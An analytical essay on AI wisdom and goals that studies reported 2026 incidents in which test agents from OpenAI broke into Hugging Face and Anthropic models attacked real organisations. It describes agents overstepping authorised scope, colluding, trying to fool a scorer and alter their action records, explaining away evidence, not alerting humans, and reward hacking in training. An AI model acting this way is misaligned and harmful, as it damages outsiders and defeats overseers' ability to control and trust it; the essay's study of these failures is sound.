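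The choice of goal can also change a measurement of ability. METR, which tests AI systems on long tasks, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, such as making the scoring program report a pass without doing the work. Counting more of these attempts as successes lengthens the estimated horizon.

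The upper figure is more than 20 times the lower one, though it is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. A model that cheats has found an effective means if the goal is to pass the scoring program, but it has failed if the goal is working software. The lower figure is therefore the right one for deciding whether to give the model a month's work. The attempts it counts as failures are more informative about how capable the model is of getting round a safeguard.

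### Tests for wisdom

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell which goal is worth pursuing. Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They define wisdom as the ability to deal well with problems that analysis can't solve because they are ambiguous, very uncertain, entirely new or too complicated to compute.

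Johnson and colleagues argue that wise people use two levels of strategy. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, handle the problem itself. Others manage the person's own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition, and include admitting ignorance, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. Suppose a widow asks an adviser whether to sell the family farm. The adviser may know the rule that nobody should make a large decision soon after a death. A wise adviser also notices when the rule doesn't fit, perhaps because the farm is losing money every week, and realises that he hasn't asked what her children want. Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are especially weak at metacognition.

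One proposal is to start with the tasks that psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people, such as describing a difficult social situation and asking what should happen next. Evaluators would score the reasoning as well as the recommendation, which is sensible because a good recommendation may be lucky. However, a language model has been trained on a great deal of wise advice and can easily write that there are many sides to a question. A better test would include cases in which the evidence is overwhelming and hesitation would be a mistake, to see whether the model stops hedging.

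In *Clarifying "Wisdom"*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) identifies a limit that better tests won't remove. He imagines an AI that is as capable as possible at everything for which objective feedback exists. It would still need standards for deciding what counts as a mistake, and some of these can't be checked against results. For example, repeating Newcomb's problem would not settle whether to take one box or both. Results also can't settle how much probability to give a hypothesis before any evidence comes in.

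This doesn't make every standard of judgement arbitrary. Forecasters can check their predictions against events, and developers can use the penalties that Andrews proposes to find contradictions. But DiGiovanni's argument implies that developers can't expect a system to acquire the remaining standards just by getting better at tasks with known answers. The system will still acquire some standards from its training text or from the tastes of whoever rates its replies.

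A sceptic may object that "wise" is only a grander way of saying "reasons well", since admitting ignorance and considering other perspectives are parts of good reasoning. This objection is largely right about the functional definition. A skilled swindler also deals with ambiguous situations, sees things from his victims' point of view and knows the limits of his information, but Aristotle would have called him clever rather than wise. The definition is a useful reminder that current tests favour problems with known answers, but "metacognition" would work just as well. "Wise" adds something only if it also covers the choice of goals, as it does in most of the philosophical accounts.

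### Whether wiser systems would have better goals

Johnson and colleagues hope that wiser AI would also be safer, because it would be less likely to pursue goals that conflict with those of its users. The best-known reason to doubt this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a system could be brilliant at planning even if its only goal were to count blades of grass.

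Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning. He deliberately avoids claiming that any goal is compatible with rationality, because some philosophers mean something richer by "rationality", and he mentions Parfit's argument about future Tuesdays. He argues that even if a fully rational agent would recognise what is good and want it, a system might be superb at finding means but lack whatever faculty that recognition requires. Followers of Hume and many of his opponents can therefore accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

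The thesis concerns what is possible, but developers also need to know what is likely, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to disfavour gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but were also more opposed to having their values changed, which would make a bad value harder to correct. The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew more capable. Mazeika's group suspects that overlapping training data is the cause. Shared data can spread a prejudice as easily as an insight, so this convergence does not show that the shared values are good.

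If "wise" includes having good goals, wiser systems will have better goals by definition, but then improving a system's reasoning is not enough to make it wise. If "wise" means skilled at metacognition, wiser systems might not have better goals. Researchers could test whether they do by training otherwise identical models with and without exercises in humility and perspective-taking, then comparing what the models choose when a selfish or cruel option has no downside for them.

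## AI agents observed acting on real systems

An AI agent's choices can affect real systems, whereas little depends on a language model's answer when researchers ask it to choose between imaginary outcomes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models with tools that let them run programs and work on a task for hours or days. Later that month Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Investigators of both incidents could read the agents' recorded reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. They describe the agents as believing and wanting things, which makes the events easier to follow, though it is debatable how literally to take those words.

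### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to use only that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

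METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents were trying to do. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended flaw. Many didn't just hand it in, because they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

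METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding answers online. Many agents already had the right flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, which fits METR's account better. But the two motives are hard to separate, since a record of another attempt might contain both an answer and a clue about the scoring. METR also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

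The scorer didn't check how agents got the flag. As METR understands it, they could have earned a perfect score just by submitting it. The agents' mistaken belief that their method would be checked was reasonable, because their instructions said that other methods would fail and they had read a paper describing such a check. Their evidence misled them, as the commander's evidence misled him about the enemy reserve.

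Correcting the mistake would probably have removed the main motive for the attack, but it wouldn't have made the agents honest. An agent that knew how the scorer worked could have submitted a flag obtained by cheating, and OpenAI would have recorded a success. Hugging Face would have been better off, but OpenAI would have had an inaccurate measure of its models' abilities and less chance of noticing the problem.

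### How well the agents pursued their goal

Some of the agents reasoned carefully about how to pass. One considered an experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's submission in more than 20%. If a pass is worth 1, the agent gave up a possible gain of less than 0.05 to avoid an expected loss of nearly 0.2.

The attack on Hugging Face was a much less careful choice. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how it would help them and joined in hoping to find something interesting. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the test, and METR couldn't determine whether they had good reason to. By 13 July no agent had found a general way to fool the scorer, although many runs had stopped abruptly before the agents could finish. An attack with such poor prospects can still make sense to an agent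 that has plenty of time, sees no better option and doesn't mind harming a stranger, but it was a poor choice for an agent that gave the harm serious weight.

Other agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing if it carries on, and that it could run an experiment that would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to gain 3 for the others. This makes sense if the agent wants as many agents as possible to pass, but not if it only wants to pass its own task. OpenAI had asked each agent to do its own task, so an agent that reasoned this way had either taken on a wider goal or let the others talk it into one. Its low estimate of its own chances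 also came from the false belief about the scorer. If it already had the correct flag, it could have submitted it and passed, and so could the others.

### Knowing the limits and ignoring them

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. METR's later findings contradict this. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their assignment. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

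A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen credentials. METR found that such concerns rarely made much difference. It also found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and that none tried.

These agents didn't need anyone to tell them where the limits were. An agent would have been incoherent if it had concluded that it ought not to attack and attacked anyway, because it would have been acting against its own judgement. But the agent that wrote "We should continue" had concluded that it should attack. It had considered the limit and given it too little weight, which is a fault in its judgement about which means are permitted.

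In a stranger case, an agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. One vetoed the email because it would manipulate a person outside the test. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the stolen credentials. It may have had two conflicting principles, or it may have had a single principle that forbade deceiving individuals but didn't cover breaking into servers. That single principle would be too narrow, but it would be consistent with both actions.

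The agents also made different decisions, even though most ran on the same model. Like the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured, these differences don't make any single agent incoherent. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the agents pursued a narrow goal with too little regard for what they were allowed to do. Their false belief about the scorer helps explain why they pursued it in ways that harmed Hugging Face.

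### Claude and the supposed simulation

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden secret. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation.

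The models initially had good reason to believe what Anthropic told them. Even a very realistic target wasn't strong evidence that it was false, because designers deliberately make such exercises realistic. The models acted differently from one another as the evidence changed.

| Model | Runs | What it met | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the same name as the fictional one | The company's systems were real; in two runs, it decided that they must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
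| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A public software registry and other outside services | This might be the real internet, but was probably staged | Continued |
| An unreleased research model | 1 | A system in an account unconnected with the exercise | The target was real | Stopped |

Anthropic says that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. In the other two, the model seems to have reached a different conclusion about the facts but continued to act the same way.

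Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious program on the registry, where other computers might install it. Early on, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, which were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anyone using the real internet in 2026 would see the same date, though it may well look odd to a model whose training text ends earlier. To publish the program, Mythos 5 had to deal with several outside services in ways that Anthropic thinks would have alerted a human participant. The program ran on fifteen real systems, but when automated scanners began installing it, Mythos 5 assumed they were part of the exercise.

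A model doesn't have to be sure that a target is real before it has reason to stop. Suppose Mythos 5's instructions justified 95% confidence that it was in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that what it met was five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 3.8 to 1, or about 79%. If winning the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real organisation costs 10, the expected utility of continuing is

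at the start: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45

after the new evidence: 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 10 = −1.31.

With these values, the model should stop once the chance that the target is real exceeds 1 in 11, so it could have had good reason to stop or ask even if it thought a simulation much more likely. Anthropic makes a similar judgement without the numbers when it says that Mythos 5 went too far regardless of what it believed about its environment.

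In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and said it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. It published a further assessment in September, based on a larger search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found a fourth case, from January, which nobody had found until August. Anthropic says the search found no other case as serious, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the September assessment contradicts the July explanation and treats the reasoning as biased.

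A model misled by its instructions is like the commander with bad intelligence, while one that finds weak reasons to believe whatever lets it continue is like the commander who dismissed his scouts. To tell the two apart, researchers could show a model the same certificates and date in a task it could finish only by concluding that the internet was real. If the model then found this evidence convincing, its goal was influencing its beliefs.

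### Why the diagnosis matters

If a false belief is the whole problem, developers can fix it with better information. The research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, so an accurate description of the test might have kept it from approaching the company at all. Mythos 5 already had evidence that it was on the real internet but explained that evidence away, so it needs training in how to handle evidence that would force it to stop. In at least two of its runs, Opus 4.7 needed to care more about whether it had permission.

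OpenAI has evidence that training contributed to its agents' behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating and the probing of off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It adds that developers often want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to penalise.

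In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software it provides to customers. Some of those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds. Many of the agents in July already knew they were out of bounds, so the instructions may work by making models give the limits more weight. That would be a reason to doubt that the agents had a fixed goal that overrode everything else. But OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

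Better reasoning remedies incoherence, but it can also make an agent with a bad goal more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. They had more time to discover that the intended method wouldn't work and to look for another. A second model that pointed out contradictions might have helped an agent that was acting against its own judgement, but it would have had few contradictions to point out to one that had decided the attack was worthwhile.

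Secure isolation protects outsiders even before investigators know which fault a model has, and both companies say they are strengthening it. But isolation during tests doesn't show whether the model will behave well once customers give it access to real systems. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. METR couldn't answer the second question about the Hugging Face incident because it was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. It also had no access to the research model, so it couldn't test whether the model would still attack if told that nobody would check its methods.

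### How far to trust recorded reasoning

An agent's recorded reasoning has some of the advantages of what officials say in private. Agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and deceiving the scorer. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% partly succeeded, though the only alterations METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. If an agent writes that it lacks permission when it isn't trying to impress anyone, that is fairly good evidence that it has registered the fact.

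What an agent writes about its reasons is weaker evidence than what it does. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, and then continued. It may have continued because of that belief, or it may have continued anyway and the belief only made the record look better. A reader who sees the reasoning and the action together can't easily tell which. Noze's article also describes a case where a monitor, a system that checks for bad behaviour, accepted the model's reasoning. That acceptance doesn't show that the reasoning was true.

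There is also too much text for people to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying but couldn't rule it out. A few clear quotations can support the finding that agents knew they were out of scope. The finding that they rarely thought about hiding from humans is less secure, because it depends on nobody having missed such thoughts in the transcripts.

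Developers can test whether a model's recorded reasoning affects its behavior by editing that reasoning. For example, they can replace "this is a simulation" with "this is a real company" and let the model continue. If the model was acting on the belief that it was in a simulation, it should now behave differently. If it behaves as before, the original sentence probably did not cause its behavior.

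### Whether the agents believed or wanted anything

A sceptic can object that this takes the agents' vocabulary too seriously. Language models learn from text by people who have beliefs and goals, so they will write "we should continue" or "our own utility" whether or not anything in them corresponds to those words. The same model will defend a network under one prompt and attack it under another, which makes it odd to speak of what the model itself wants. OpenAI's account of training also suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents had learned to probe systems and answer messages by habit because doing so had earned rewards. That would explain why many of them joined the attack without much thought about how it would help.

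Habit explains less well why agents that already had the right flag spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Someone who knew only the facts about the scorer would have expected them to hand in the flag, but someone who knew what the agents had read about the scorer, and assumed they were trying to pass, could have predicted roughly what they did. Dennett's method predicts people in the same way, and a false belief is a good test of it because it leads to a different prediction than the facts do. This is some evidence that the agents had states that worked like beliefs, whether or not they had any experience of believing.

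Their goals are less certain. An agent might have joined the attack because it wanted to pass the test, wanted whatever training had rewarded, or wanted to please the other agents. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to these agents as it does to people. Investigators could still narrow the possibilities by giving a model tasks in which these goals conflict, such as one where the only way to help the other agents is to report honestly that the task is impossible.
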